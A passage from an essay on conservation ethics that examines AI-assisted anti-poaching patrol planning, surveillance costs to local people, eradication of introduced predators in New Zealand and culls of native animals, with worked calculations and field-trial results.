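Kaehrle and colleagues think such cases involve more than a risk of injury. They say an animal has privacy to the extent that others have limited access to information about it. Many animals behave as if privacy matters to them, by seeking seclusion, hiding food or directing their calls at particular listeners. Human privacy generally protects well-being and other important interests, which supports a general duty to respect it without proof of harm in each case. If the same reasoning holds for animals, publishing the location of an owl's roost needs a justification even if nobody ever visits.

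Coghlan and Cardilini disagree about the concept and would reserve the word "privacy" for animals that avoid observation for its own sake. On their view, an owl that hides to escape injury has an interest only in safety. Another difficulty, which Kaehrle and colleagues themselves concede, is that animals have no idea how people store and use information. A woman who finds a hidden camera in her bedroom is wronged and distressed even if nobody has watched the film, but an owl will never find out that it was filmed.

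This weakens the comparison with people, but part of the argument still holds. Nobody can take back a published location or know in advance who will read it, so it makes sense to restrict access to the locations of vulnerable animals by default, whatever one calls the interest at stake. Secrecy can also do harm, since a planner who doesn't know about a nest may approve a road through it. Giving precise data to the people who need it, and delayed or blurred data to everyone else, solves most of the problem.

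### Planning a survey

1. Write down the decision that the data will serve, and which results would change it. If a manager would fence a colony whether it held 80 pairs or 120, a survey to tell those numbers apart disturbs the birds for nothing.
2. Choose the least disturbing sensor that can answer the question. Existing records come first, then sound recorders and unbaited cameras, then drones, and tags last. Doohan, Hoefer and colleagues, in *Passive acoustic monitoring predicts higher avian diversity metrics than traditional bird surveys*, got higher diversity figures from recorders in several Australian regions, so the gentler method isn't always the weaker one. But someone should check a sample of the detections, because false reports also raise diversity.
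3. Set a stopping rule before starting. One part concerns harm: a pilot might end any flight that puts more than a tenth of the flock into the air, and a team might suspend collaring after a first death until it knows the cause. The other part concerns the answer. Once the estimate is precise enough for the decision, the flights should stop and the collars should come off, if removing them doesn't require another dangerous capture.
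4. Check whether disturbance is distorting the data. Warning signs include counts that drop with each repeated flight, animals that stare at a camera and then stop passing it, and tagged animals that move less or die sooner than untagged ones. Flying at two heights, or leaving some cameras unbaited, shows how much the method itself changes the result. A bird that has fled from the drone will be missing from the count, and a manager who takes the low count at face value may start killing predators to reverse a decline that never happened.

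## Predicting and preventing poaching

Poaching is illegal hunting or trapping, and conservation ethics and animal welfare mostly agree that people should stop it. A ranger who removes a wire snare from a forest path protects both the animal that would have walked into it and that animal's species. No animal has to die for this, unlike on Rakiura. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that poachers killed about 100,000 African elephants between 2010 and 2012, and that traffickers took about 8.5 million pangolins from West and Central Africa between 2014 and 2021.

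Conservationists and animal welfare advocates disagree over which animals to protect first. Much anti-poaching technology focuses on rhinos, elephants, pangolins or tigers. Snares also catch wild pigs and antelope, and an animal that breaks free may live for weeks with the wire cutting into its leg. If its species is common, a conservationist may see little reason to spend money protecting it. Someone who cares about each sentient animal would consider the injury as bad for a pig as for a tiger, and would send patrols wherever they prevent the most suffering.

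### Learning where the snares are

Much of the research on predicting poaching concerns one program, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS). *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) explains how it works. Rangers carry GPS units and record the snares, cartridges and camps they find. The program divides the park into squares one kilometre across and describes each by its terrain, its animals, its distance from roads and villages, and how far rangers recently walked in it. It then learns which kinds of square tend to produce signs of poaching and maps the risk for the coming months.

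A snare proves that someone was poaching, but a patrol that finds nothing may have missed snares that were well hidden. In Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, only 155 of 43,269 patrol records showed any poaching. PAWS therefore trains several models, each without the "nothing found" records from patrols shorter than a given distance, and combines their predictions.

Kong and colleagues' newer program, WILDFLOW, separately estimates the chance that poachers were there and the chance that rangers would have noticed. Suppose a square has snares with probability *r*, and each visit finds them, if they are there, with probability *q*. After *n* visits that find nothing, the chance that the square has snares is

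*r*(1 − *q*)ⁿ ÷ [*r*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *r*].

If *r*, the initial chance of poaching in a square, is 0.3 and *q*, the chance that a visit detects it, is 0.4, one visit that finds nothing lowers the chance of poaching only to about 0.20, and three lower it to about 0.08. On old records from two Ugandan parks, WILDFLOW ranked squares better than the next-best method, by 7 per cent in one park and 10 per cent in the other. But its average scores were only 0.41 and 0.21 out of a possible 1, and its developers have not yet tested it in the field.

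Neither program can learn much about places where rangers never go. If patrols have kept to the roads, the records will show poaching near roads. A manager who follows the map will then send more patrols there, and what they find will seem to confirm the map.

### A game between rangers and poachers

Even an accurate map goes out of date once rangers act on it. Fei Fang, one of PAWS's developers, told Design World that poachers who see patrols favouring some areas will put their snares elsewhere. In 2015 Fang, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe proposed "green security games" to plan for this. These are a form of Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds (*Compendium of Advances in Game Theory*, 2025). Rangers choose how often to patrol each area, and poachers watch the patrols before choosing where to set snares.

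Take one patrol and two areas. A poacher would get 10 animals from the richer area and 5 from the poorer one, but nothing if the patrol is there that day. The patrol visits the richer area with probability *p* and otherwise visits the poorer one. The poacher can therefore expect 10(1 − *p*) animals from the richer area and 5*p* from the poorer. If these differ, the poacher picks the better one, so the rangers do best by making them equal:

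10(1 − *p*) = 5*p*, which gives *p* = 2/3.

The poacher then expects to take about 3.3 animals wherever he goes. If the patrol always guarded the richer area, he would take 5 from the other, and if the rangers chose an area by coin toss, he would take 5 on average from the richer one. The schedule also has to be random, because if the patrol guarded the richer area for two days and the other area on the third, a poacher who knew the timetable would go to the richer area on the third day and take 10.

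This answer assumes that patrols never miss a snare. If a patrol stops the poacher only half the time, the equation becomes 10(1 − *p*/2) = 5(1 − (1 − *p*)/2), and *p* rises to 1. The rangers should then spend all their time in the richer area.

The two ethics also diverge in this game. Suppose the richer area holds common antelope, the poorer one holds five rare cats, and the poacher values each animal equally. If the rangers guard the antelope slightly less than two thirds of the time, he will go after the antelope and leave the cats alone. He would also leave the cats alone if the rangers never guarded the antelope, but he would then take ten antelope instead of about three. A program whose objective function counts only rare species would score the two plans the same.

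Real parks have thousands of squares, and patrols must start and finish at a ranger post. Poachers also don't always choose the best square, so PAWS relies on its predictions of their behaviour. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) describes a way to plan patrols that work well against a range of possible behaviour.

PAWS also discounts predictions that it is unsure of. It scores a square as

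*g* × (1 − *βv*),

where *g* is the predicted chance of finding poaching, *v* is the uncertainty of that prediction, and *β* sets how cautious the plan should be. With *β* at 1, a square with a predicted chance of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.20, which puts it below a square with a chance of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1. This helps rangers avoid wasted journeys. But uncertainty is highest where patrols have been rare, so a cautious plan keeps rangers out of the places they know least about. Xu and her co-authors suggest that managers could use the uncertainty map the other way, to choose places to explore. Setting aside a fixed share of patrols for that purpose seems wise in any park that relies on such a program.

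The paper's calculations show the cautious plans detecting 30 per cent more snares on average. These calculations use the same formula that the planner was maximising, and nobody measured the improvement in a park.

### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

The researchers did test the accuracy of the risk maps in parks. In the first trial, in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers were sent to two predicted hotspots for a month and found poaching, but there was no control group. A second trial there covered 27 areas of high or low predicted risk. It lasted eight months according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), but five according to Kong and colleagues. Only 9 per cent of the areas were high-risk.

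Larger tests followed in Murchison Falls National Park, also in Uganda, from November 2017 to March 2018, and in Srepok from December 2018 to March 2019. The researchers chose places that rangers had seldom patrolled, so that the program couldn't succeed by repeating old patterns. They sorted these places into high, medium and low risk and didn't tell the rangers which was which. The results below combine the two trials in each park.

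| Predicted risk | Murchison Falls: squares with poaching | Srepok: squares with poaching |
|---|---|---|
| High | 23 of 54 (43%) | 21 of 64 (33%) |
| Medium | 12 of 55 (22%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Low | 3 of 23 (13%) | None |

Xu and colleagues report that differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, with *p*-values of 0.011 for Murchison Falls and 0.023 and 0.007 for the two Srepok trials. The Srepok result is more convincing because rangers covered comparable distances in all three risk groups. In Murchison Falls they walked about 5 kilometres in each high-risk square but only 2.1 in each medium-risk one, which gave them more opportunity to find poaching in the high-risk squares. Per 100 kilometres walked, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk squares, 10.4 medium-risk squares and 5.2 low-risk squares. On that measure, the program distinguished low-risk squares from the rest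 but not high-risk squares from medium-risk ones.

In the most quoted result, rangers in Srepok removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. This is weak evidence for the software because there was again no control group and the sanctuary had more than doubled its number of rangers since 2016. Rangers also found poaching in 32 squares that month, whereas they found it in only 19 squares of the test areas during the entire first trial, so some of the snares probably came from outside those areas.

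The tests taught the developers how rangers work. According to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020), rangers follow clues such as trampled grass, so it was unrealistic to give them an exact path. Teams in Srepok also camped overnight and needed sites near running water.

### What parks use in 2025 and 2026

PAWS reached managers through SMART (the Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool), the software many parks use to keep patrol records. WCS's *SMART Technology Transforms Conservation* announced a test version of PAWS's predictions as part of SMART 7. SMART also describes a trial in Belize that tested PAWS, which had worked well for snares, on illegal logging and poaching with guns.

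Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that SMART is used at 1,200 sites. EarthRanger, which shows the live positions of rangers, vehicles and collared animals, is used at more than 900. The two are merging into one product, SERCA, and SMART will eventually disappear. WCS's *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation* (2025) lists AI among the innovations that SERCA should help parks adopt, but doesn't mention PAWS. The number of sites with SMART doesn't show how many use predictions, or even their own records. Rony García, who organises patrols with SMART in Guatemala, told Mongabay that "very few people are really analyzing what is happening".

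Other systems report poaching as it happens. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* describes TrailGuard AI, a camera that recognises tigers and people and alerts rangers about 30 seconds after something triggers it. But an earlier system of 27 cameras at Welgevonden, a South African reserve, suffered from weak phone signals, and elephants destroyed some of the cameras.

iAfrica's *South African AI Collars Now on 2,000 Animals* reports on a foot collar that detects abnormal behaviour in a rhino and grades its alerts grey, amber or red. A red alert usually sends up a drone with a thermal camera before any team sets out. Poachers killed 352 rhinos in South Africa in 2025, 16 per cent fewer than the 420 they killed in 2024, but nothing in those totals shows how much the collars contributed.

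### Whether animals are safer

Most published results measure ranger activity. ATTA's *Open-source tools drive anti-poaching gains in Africa* (2025) reports that patrols in Zambia's Kafue National Park, where managers combine SMART and EarthRanger, covered more than 210,000 kilometres and made 322 apprehensions in 2021. It also mentions falling threats and stable or rising numbers of carnivores. These outcomes matter more than activity counts, but better patrolling is only one possible cause of them.

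Snare counts are especially hard to interpret because they depend on both how many snares poachers set and what share of them rangers find. If rangers find a fifth of 100 snares, they remove 20 and leave 80. If poachers then set 300 and rangers still find a fifth, they remove 60 and leave 240. A patrol that deterred every poacher would find no snares. Poachers may also move to the next square, so finds can fall in the patrolled area while animals die just outside it.

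The best independent evidence, from rhino reserves, is discouraging. In *Dehorning reduces rhino poaching*, Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) studied 11 southern African reserves where poachers killed 1,985 rhinos between 2017 and 2023, about 6.5 per cent of the population each year. The reserves spent about $74 million, mostly on rangers, tracking dogs, access controls and detection cameras, which contributed to more than 700 arrests. Kuiper and colleagues found no statistical evidence that these measures reduced poaching, but they found that cutting off the rhinos' horns did.

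Patrols may still reduce poaching despite this result. The ecologist Jasper Eikelboom pointed out in Science News' *Preemptively cutting rhinos' horns cuts poaching* that patrols were probably running throughout the study, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Reserves under heavier attack may also buy more equipment, which would make the equipment look ineffective. The study didn't test PAWS either. Even so, its findings mean that anyone who claims cameras or software save rhinos should show deaths avoided as well as arrests.

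In *To reduce rhino poaching by a lot, cut off their horns* (Okoth, 2025), Kuiper suggested a possible reason for the result, which is that poachers may have inside information. In the game, if the poacher learns each morning where the patrol is going, the two-thirds strategy lets him take 5 animals on two days out of three and 10 on the other. He averages about 6.7 a day, twice as many as before and more than if the patrol had always stayed in the richer area.

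Dehorning burdens the rhino it protects, because a vet has to sedate the animal and repeat the procedure as the horn regrows. This is easier to defend to an animal advocate than a cull, since the rhino that undergoes the procedure also benefits from it. But poachers still killed 111 dehorned rhinos, and they may turn to horned rhinos elsewhere, according to University of Cape Town's *UCT-led study finds dehorning rhinos reduces poaching*.

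### The cost to people who live near the animals

A camera that can detect a poacher can also detect someone collecting firewood. In one survey cited in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, more than 90 per cent of researchers said their camera traps had photographed people, usually by accident. PAWS, which uses distance from villages to predict poaching, can also learn to rate land near a village as high-risk. Residents then meet more patrols, which record more offences there, and those records raise the predicted risk on the next map.

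*When saving rhinos means watching people* (Ngwenya, 2026) describes a control room near South Africa's Kruger National Park that logs the number plate, time and position of every vehicle crossing the perimeter. Ngwenya asked four public agencies who controls such data and who may see it, and none had released any records when he published. The technology lawyer Nerushka Bowan told him that South Africa's data protection law allows exemptions for security and doesn't directly cover misidentification or false accusations.

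Few visitors are poachers, so false positives can outnumber correct detections, as they can in a search for a rare animal. Suppose 10,000 cars enter a park in a month and ten carry poachers. A system that flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will also flag about 100 innocent drivers. If armed rangers respond to each flag, a mistake could lead to someone's death.

Johan Jooste, who designed Kruger's strategy, calls military methods a professional response to necessity. He says early warning was meant to help rangers avoid running into armed poachers and exchanging fire. This is a serious argument because rangers' lives count too, but it supports watching for armed gangs at night much better than it supports keeping records of everyone who drives past.

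A planner can include these harms in the game. Suppose each patrol in the poorer area leads to searches of innocent villagers, and the manager considers this as bad as losing *h* animals. Patrolling there a third of the time is still the best plan if *h* is below 5, but above 5 the patrol should stay in the richer area. Many people would refuse to trade a villager's treatment against antelope, and for them a constraint is better. A park could, for example, let rangers use predictions to decide where to walk but never whom to stop, and require software to blur faces unless an investigator has a reason to see them. In a report on a 2022 workshop, written with conservation managers, Xu and colleagues ask planners to check for harm to marginalised groups and to test a plan on a small scale first. To do that, a park would have to record every stop and search, including those that found nothing,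 and let the villagers see the totals.

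## Deciding whether to remove an introduced species

Removing an introduced species, unlike stopping poachers, usually requires killing animals. A manager considering it has five questions to answer. Is the species causing the harm? Would removing it end the harm? Can people reach every animal? Can they keep others from coming back? What else would change? It makes sense to answer them in that order because an early "no" can make the rest unnecessary. For example, if rats are suspected of killing an island's birds but the cause is a disease, there is little reason to work out whether trappers could catch every rat.

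### Whether the species is to blame

An introduced predator can share an island with a declining bird without causing the decline, since the people who brought the predator often cleared the forest too. Better evidence of the cause comes from nest cameras, tracking individual animals, and comparing places with and without the predator. The Department of Conservation's *What you need to know now feral cats are on the Predator* (2025) reports that one cat killed 102 short-tailed bats in a week in 2010, but this doesn't show how much cats affect bats in general. The figure for kea, New Zealand's mountain parrots, is more useful. In 2020, predators killed 40 per cent of the monitored kea around two mountain passes, and cats and stoats each accounted for half of those deaths. Removing only the cats could have prevented at most half of them.

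In 2023 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, found that invasive species had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions and were the only cause of 16 per cent. Most of the extinctions they contributed to therefore had other causes as well.

### What an animal's origin predicts

In 2011 the ecologist Mark Davis and 18 colleagues argued in *Nature* that conservationists should judge species by their effects, not their origins. One of their examples was the mountain pine beetle, a native insect suspected of killing more trees in North America than any other insect. Daniel Simberloff replied in a letter backed by 141 scientists that conservationists don't oppose introduced species as such, and that some of these species do little visible harm for decades before they spread.

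Simberloff and other colleagues followed this in 2012 with a count of plants in the United States. They found that established introduced plants were 40 times as likely as native ones to be known as invasive. Some of that gap may exist because many botanists reserve the word "invasive" for introduced plants.

Experiments on predators are more convincing. Pälvi Salo and colleagues combined the results of many of them in 2007 and found that introduced predators affected their prey about twice as strongly as native ones did. A likely reason is that the prey have no defence against a hunter that is new to them. According to the Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026), the country's strategy for removing predators, many native animals evolved among predators that hunted by sight, so they freeze or rely on camouflage. These responses work poorly against predators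 that hunt by scent, such as stoats.

For large plant-eating mammals, origin seems to matter much less. In 2024 Erick Lundgren and colleagues analysed 221 studies and found no evidence that introduced ones affected plants differently from native ones. Size and diet predicted their effects better, and the larger animals that eat plants in bulk tended to increase plant diversity. This is a good reason not to assume that a wild horse or deer is damaging a forest just because people introduced it, but it is little help in judging the effects of cats on an island of ground-nesting birds.

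A species' introduced origin is evidence of risk, but the strength of that evidence depends on the kind of animal. IPBES counted about 37,000 established introduced species, of which more than 3,500, or roughly one in ten, have documented harmful effects. That is enough to justify watching new arrivals closely, and it can justify removing a few animals before anyone has proved harm, since there may be too many to remove by then. Once researchers have measured a population's effects, its origin adds little except a warning that some effects may be delayed.

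None of this bears on how much an animal's suffering matters. Poisoning with 1080 is as bad for a rat in New Zealand as it would be for a rat in Asia, even if a holist is right that the New Zealand rat has no place in the native community.

Abbate and Fischer (2019), in *Don't Demean "Invasives"*, argue that calling any species invasive is wrongful discrimination. They apply Deborah Hellman's view that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans them. On this view, a landlord who rents only to white tenants wrongs Black applicants even though none of them had a right to the flat. Abbate and Fischer think Florida's wildlife agency similarly wrongs green iguanas when it classes them as invasive and urges homeowners to kill them.

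The comparison is strained, because on Hellman's account a distinction is demeaning largely because of its meaning in a shared history, and iguanas have no part in that history except as its objects. But Abbate and Fischer also allow that killing iguanas might be permissible if conservationists "kill equally". Managers can usefully test their decision by asking whether they would also kill a native animal that did the same damage. If they wouldn't, they need a reason other than the damage to kill the introduced one.

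The label "invasive" can also be used in place of an argument. *Framing the Raccoon*, a study of policy documents from Berlin and the state of Hesse, found that the documents treated "invasive" status as advance permission to manage raccoons, though the status didn't justify any particular method. It also found that they sometimes presented local or merely possible effects as a general threat.

### The record on islands

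Most of the evidence about removal comes from islands. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 reported attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates on 998 islands up to 2019. It gives a success rate of 88 per cent (1,081 of 1,227), which excludes 167 attempts after which the animals came back. Counting those as failures lowers the overall rate to about 78 per cent and the rate for rats from 88 to 72 per cent.

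The 88 per cent figure concerns whether people can reach every animal, while the 78 per cent figure is closer to the chance that the island stays clear. Both may be too high because people underreport failures, as Spatz and colleagues acknowledge. IPBES also cites the 88 per cent figure, but from the same records, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The averages also combine very different cases. Completed attempts succeeded 73 per cent of the time against mice and 96 per cent against stoats and similar animals. On inhabited islands the overall rate was 82 per cent. Half the successful rat eradications covered about 10 hectares or less, but the Department of Conservation hopes to remove every rat from Rakiura, which covers 186,000 hectares.

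Native animals have usually benefited from the removal of introduced species. A 2016 review led by Holly Jones found that removing introduced mammals helped 236 native species and harmed seven. According to *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions*, the same review documented 123 cases in which native species returned to places where they had died out. After the rat eradication on a Brazilian island described in *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population*, masked boobies and a lizard found only in the island's archipelago increased, while land crabs showed no change. The effects can also reach the sea, because seabird droppings fertilise the water. *Island restoration to rebuild seabird populations and amplify coral reef functioning* cites research showing that fish grow faster on reefs beside rat-free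 islands in the Indian Ocean.

The ratio of 236 to seven probably overstates the benefits, because researchers mostly count the species they hope to help. *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories* notes that monitoring seldom continues after managers confirm that the target species is gone, and when it does, it usually covers only a few species.

Removal also helps some islands much more than others. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals on insular threatened vertebrate populations* estimates that controlling or eradicating invasive mammals could prevent 41 to 75 per cent of the local extinctions its model predicts for threatened island vertebrates. This could halve the risk for highly threatened birds and mammals on small, dry islands, but may do little on large, wet ones. Yet cats nearly wiped out the pukunui on Rakiura,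 which is large and wet, so a global average can't replace evidence from the island itself.

### When removing one pest releases another

On Macquarie Island, halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica, managers killed the last cats in 2000. Rabbits, which the cats had eaten, then multiplied and stripped much of the vegetation. Dana Bergstrom and colleagues blamed the removal of the cats. Other ecologists replied that a virus used to control the rabbits had become less effective. Managers later eradicated the rabbits, rats and mice as well.

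The link is clearer on Hauturu (Little Barrier Island) in New Zealand, where Cook's petrels nest in burrows. The petrels raised fewer chicks after people removed the cats, apparently because the cats had been keeping rat numbers down. The petrels did much better once people removed the rats too.

New Zealand's predator strategy raises the same worry about mice and hedgehogs, which could undo some of the gains once rats, stoats and cats are gone, so it lists both for research. A manager elsewhere could start more cheaply by listing what the target species eats and competes with, then deciding which of those animals would be a problem in larger numbers. If one of them is another introduced mammal, it may be best to remove both species together or neither. This step matters particularly to animal advocates, because the deaths caused by removing cats from Macquarie may include every rabbit that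 managers later had to kill.

### The last possums in the Perth Valley

The sea keeps most animals from returning to an island. Mainland managers need a substitute, and the best-documented attempt without a fence is in South Westland, on New Zealand's South Island. *Targeted Mop up and Robust Response Tools Can Achieve and Maintain Possum* (Cook and Mulgan, 2022) describes how Zero Invasive Predators (ZIP), a non-profit that employs Mulgan, cleared possums from 11,642 hectares around the Perth River, of which about 8,700 were possum habitat. Cold, fast rivers and permanent snow surround most of the area.

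Helicopters spread 1080 in two operations that ended in July 2019, and detections of possums fell by more than 99 per cent. To find the survivors, ZIP used 142 automatic cameras in the forest, each beside a device that put out fresh mayonnaise every night. The cameras recorded possums in two places.

In the lower valley, cameras recorded possums 62 times before March 2020, when ZIP dropped more poison on 863 hectares to kill rats. After that the cameras recorded none. Cook and Mulgan believe that people on the ground would eventually have caught these possums, but the poison killed them first, so nobody knows how long it would have taken.

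The upper valley had only two possums, an adult female and a young male. Over nine months, the cameras detected them ten times at five sites. A single camera then detected them nine times in about ten weeks, probably because the two had found each other. Left alone, they might have started a new population. ZIP caught one on 11 June 2020 and the other, the last probable survivor, on 29 June, 11 months after the initial poisoning ended.

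New possums kept arriving. Trappers caught eight in two years, or four a year, though with so few animals the long-run rate could be anywhere from about two to eight a year. All eight turned up around the same headwaters, where the river sometimes runs low. The Department of Conservation calls this "elimination", meaning no resident animals remain and newcomers don't get to breed. It reserves "eradication" for places the animals can't re-enter.

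Elimination depends on finding newcomers quickly. In the first years, people collected the cameras' memory cards every six to eight weeks, by which time a possum could have moved on. ZIP has since built cameras that sense body heat and recognise possums, rats and stoats. RNZ's *Project aims to eliminate every possum, rat and stoat from South Westland* (2025) describes how a camera sends a snapshot to staff, who check the identification within 24 hours of the sighting. Each camera needs a visit only about every nine months. According to RNZ's *Predator Free South Westland nears eradication goal*, there were 1,200 of these cameras by early 2026, and the project had grown to more than 110,000 hectares, with about 10,000 hectares of farmland left to clear.

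People still choose the response. A dog may track a possum for someone to shoot, or a ranger may set a cage trap. If rats were breeding in the back country, the team would probably drop poison again. Rats, stoats and possums still get in by crossing the rivers when they are low, using bridges and perhaps riding in vehicles, so the team now also kills animals on the far side of the rivers.

The project has cost about 50 million New Zealand dollars, and keeping the area clear costs close to $30 a hectare each year. Cook and Mulgan put ordinary aerial control of possums, rats and stoats at $12 to $16 a hectare each time, or about $4 to $5 a hectare per year if managers repeat it every three years. The prices date from different years and ZIP expects its own costs to fall, but on present figures managers could not justify elimination here as a way to save money.

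The case for eradicating predators has to rest on how much more wildlife gains when they are absent than when they are scarce. So far, much of the evidence comes from rangers and a tour operator, who told RNZ about changes such as flocks of kākāriki (small parakeets) where there had been almost none. These reports are encouraging, but a comparison with similar forest under ordinary predator control would be much stronger evidence.

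### Counting the dead under control and eradication

Someone who counts individual animals has a different reason to compare the two policies. Take an invented valley with 1,000 possums. Under sustained control, managers kill 500 at once and then 150 a year to hold the number down. Under eradication, they kill all 1,000 and then four newcomers a year. After *t* years the totals are

control: 500 + 150*t*
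eradication: 1,000 + 4*t*.

These are equal when 146*t* = 500, after about 3.4 years. From then on, eradication has killed fewer animals, and the difference grows every year.

If the managers kill 1,000 possums but the attempt fails because more soon move in from the next valley, they go back to killing 150 a year.

| Years after the start | Control | Eradication succeeds | Eradication fails, then control |
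|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1,020 | 1,750 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,040 | 2,500 |
| 30 | 5,000 | 1,120 | 5,500 |

A failure of this kind causes 500 extra deaths that are never offset later. Eradication has the lower expected number of deaths only if its chance of success is greater than 3.4 ÷ *t*, where *t* is the number of years considered. This threshold is 34 per cent over ten years and 68 per cent over five. At the 78 per cent success rate from the island records, eradication has the lower expected number of deaths over any period longer than about four and a half years.

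Some failures do less harm than this. If a handful of survivors take more than about three years and four months to grow back to 500, and nobody kills any in the meantime, the failed attempt will have killed fewer possums by then than control would have. But managers who try again may kill another 1,000. If the second attempt succeeds and comes soon after the first, it takes about ten years from the start before eradication has killed fewer possums in total than control would have.

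The figure of four a year is the easiest to get wrong. If managers also kill 100 animals a year outside the valley to stop them coming in, the crossover moves from 3.4 years to about 11. If they kill 150 a year outside, there is no crossover. A programme that reports only the deaths inside its boundary will understate how many animals it kills.

The totals also don't reflect how much the animals suffer as they die. People used poison in 95 per cent of the successful rat eradications, whereas control can sometimes rely on traps that kill faster, so eradication may cause more suffering even with fewer deaths. Eradication also leaves no possums, whereas control leaves about 500 alive, and anyone who thinks that a possum's life is usually good for the possum will see that as a serious loss.

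### New Zealand's decision on feral cats

Predator Free 2050 is New Zealand's programme to eradicate selected predators from the whole country by 2050. Its targets had been rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels since 2016. The government announced in late 2025 that it would add feral cats, and did so in its strategy for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026. The programme does not target pet or stray cats.

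The strategy doesn't call for nationwide eradication yet. Until 2030 it focuses on research, cheaper ways to defend cleared areas, and continued control where threatened species need it. It has five measurable goals, including clearing one city of predators and making half the population aware of the programme. None of these goals concerns suffering, though the strategy calls for humane tools.

The Department of Conservation says more than 90 per cent of 3,398 public submissions called for feral cats to be added "and/or" for better management of cats overall. That figure could include people who wanted only more neutering of pets, so it doesn't show how many people support eradication.

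The case for removing cats is strongest on the earliest of the five questions. Cats plainly kill threatened animals, and removing the cats would prevent some of those deaths, though stoats would still kill kea. The case is weaker on whether every cat can be reached. The Department admits that it has few tools for large, remote areas, and it is testing a new meat bait.

Keeping cats from coming back may be harder still. Unlike rats and stoats in South Westland, cats are commonly kept as pets and allowed to roam at night. About 40 per cent of New Zealand households have a cat, and an abandoned pet or a stray can have feral kittens. The government accepts in its strategy that success will require national rules on cat ownership.

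SPCA, New Zealand's main animal welfare charity, works through the seven principles for ethical wildlife control agreed by experts in Vancouver in its *Predator Free 2050 Strategy Review* (2025), written before the strategy appeared. SPCA accepts that people may need to control introduced animals to protect native ones, but warns that a promise to eradicate feral cats may not be achievable. About a quarter of owners haven't microchipped their cats, so SPCA wants trappers to scan every cat they catch, however wild it seems. It also opposes all poisons because of what they do to animals that are still conscious, whereas the Department of Conservation describes its own methods, including toxic bait, as humane.

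SPCA also cites the concern that trying to eradicate a species instead of suppressing it could mean many more deaths. In the invented valley this is true for the first three years, and it stays true if the attempt fails and the animals soon return. But the submission also reports research that found light or one-off culling of cats reduced their numbers briefly and then left more cats than before. Such limited control can therefore be the worst choice for both cats and birds, since cats die and the birds are no safer.

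People have eradicated cats from dozens of islands, and 87 per cent of completed attempts have succeeded. Alley Cat Rescue (2026), an American charity, wants New Zealand to sterilise cats instead, and says that killing them "guarantees failure" because others move into the empty territory. This is wrong as a general claim, but it is much more plausible near a town, where new cats arrive every year.

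That difference suggests a more limited policy than the national target. On an island with no pets, a single well-planned eradication can protect the birds and avoid the need to kill many more cats over the following decades. On the mainland, the Department could kill cats only where they threaten rare species, and do so thoroughly, until neutering and microchipping have cut off the supply of new feral cats.

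## Deciding whether to cull native animals

Conservationists can argue for culling an introduced species on the grounds that it doesn't belong where it is, but culling native animals needs another justification. It is also harder to finish. Managers don't want to eradicate badgers from England or koalas from Victoria, so they reduce the population and it grows back. People have often caused the overpopulation themselves by killing off predators, planting food, or fencing animals into a reserve that is too small for them.

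### What "overabundant" means

Managers often justify culls of native animals by calling a population overabundant. The word means that there are more animals than there should be, so using it requires a standard for how many there should be. In 1981 the ecologist Graeme Caughley pointed out that people use several standards without separating them. The animals may be so numerous that they starve, they may be destroying plants or other wildlife that people want to keep, or there may be more of them than the neighbours will tolerate.

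Each standard needs its own evidence, and even an accurate count of the animals isn't enough for any of them. Researchers can detect starvation from body condition and death rates. They can measure damage to plants by fencing deer out of some plots and comparing those plots with open ground. Surveys and damage claims indicate how well people tolerate the animals, and paying compensation can sometimes raise that tolerance without any change to the herd. A herd can also meet one standard and fail another, for instance if the deer are well fed but eat every oak seedling.

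WWF-Australia (2025) notes that koalas are officially endangered in New South Wales and Queensland but considered overabundant in parts of western Victoria. Koalas can be both because a threat category describes a whole region, while overabundance depends on how many koalas a particular forest can feed.

### Killing some animals to save others of their kind

If starvation is the standard for deciding to cull, the cull is supposed to help the population itself. In *Can killing individual, wild animals directly protect their population?*, Treves, Markosyan and Paquet ask when killing a few animals can do that. They separate direct effects, where the dead animal was a threat to the others, from indirect ones, where the killing produces something that protects the survivors, such as hunting fees or public goodwill. A claim of indirect protection needs evidence for each step between the killing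 and the protection of the survivors.

Treves and colleagues identify four ways that killing some animals might directly save others, all of them narrow. Killing an animal that spreads a deadly disease could save others, if the shooters mostly hit infected animals. Killing a cannibal or an infanticidal male could too, but such behaviour rarely threatens a whole population. Killing some animals in a famine might leave enough food for the rest. Killing a few to make the others fear people would work only indirectly, since the survivors must notice the death, learn from it, and then avoid being shot. In every case, they require that more animals survive than would have survived without the killing, and they want managers to test lethal methods against non-lethal ones, preferably in randomised trials.

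For example, suppose half of a herd of 1,000 deer would starve over the winter without a cull. Managers shoot 300 at random, and 580 of the remaining 700 survive because each has more to eat. The cull passes because 80 more deer survive than would have without it. If only 500 survive, just as many deer die as would have without the cull, and the managers have only changed which ones.

Treves and colleagues add that the animals killed must use more food than those the cull is meant to save. This requirement seems too strong. Hungry deer can strip plants so badly that less grows back, and when that happens, removing even an average deer may save more than one other.

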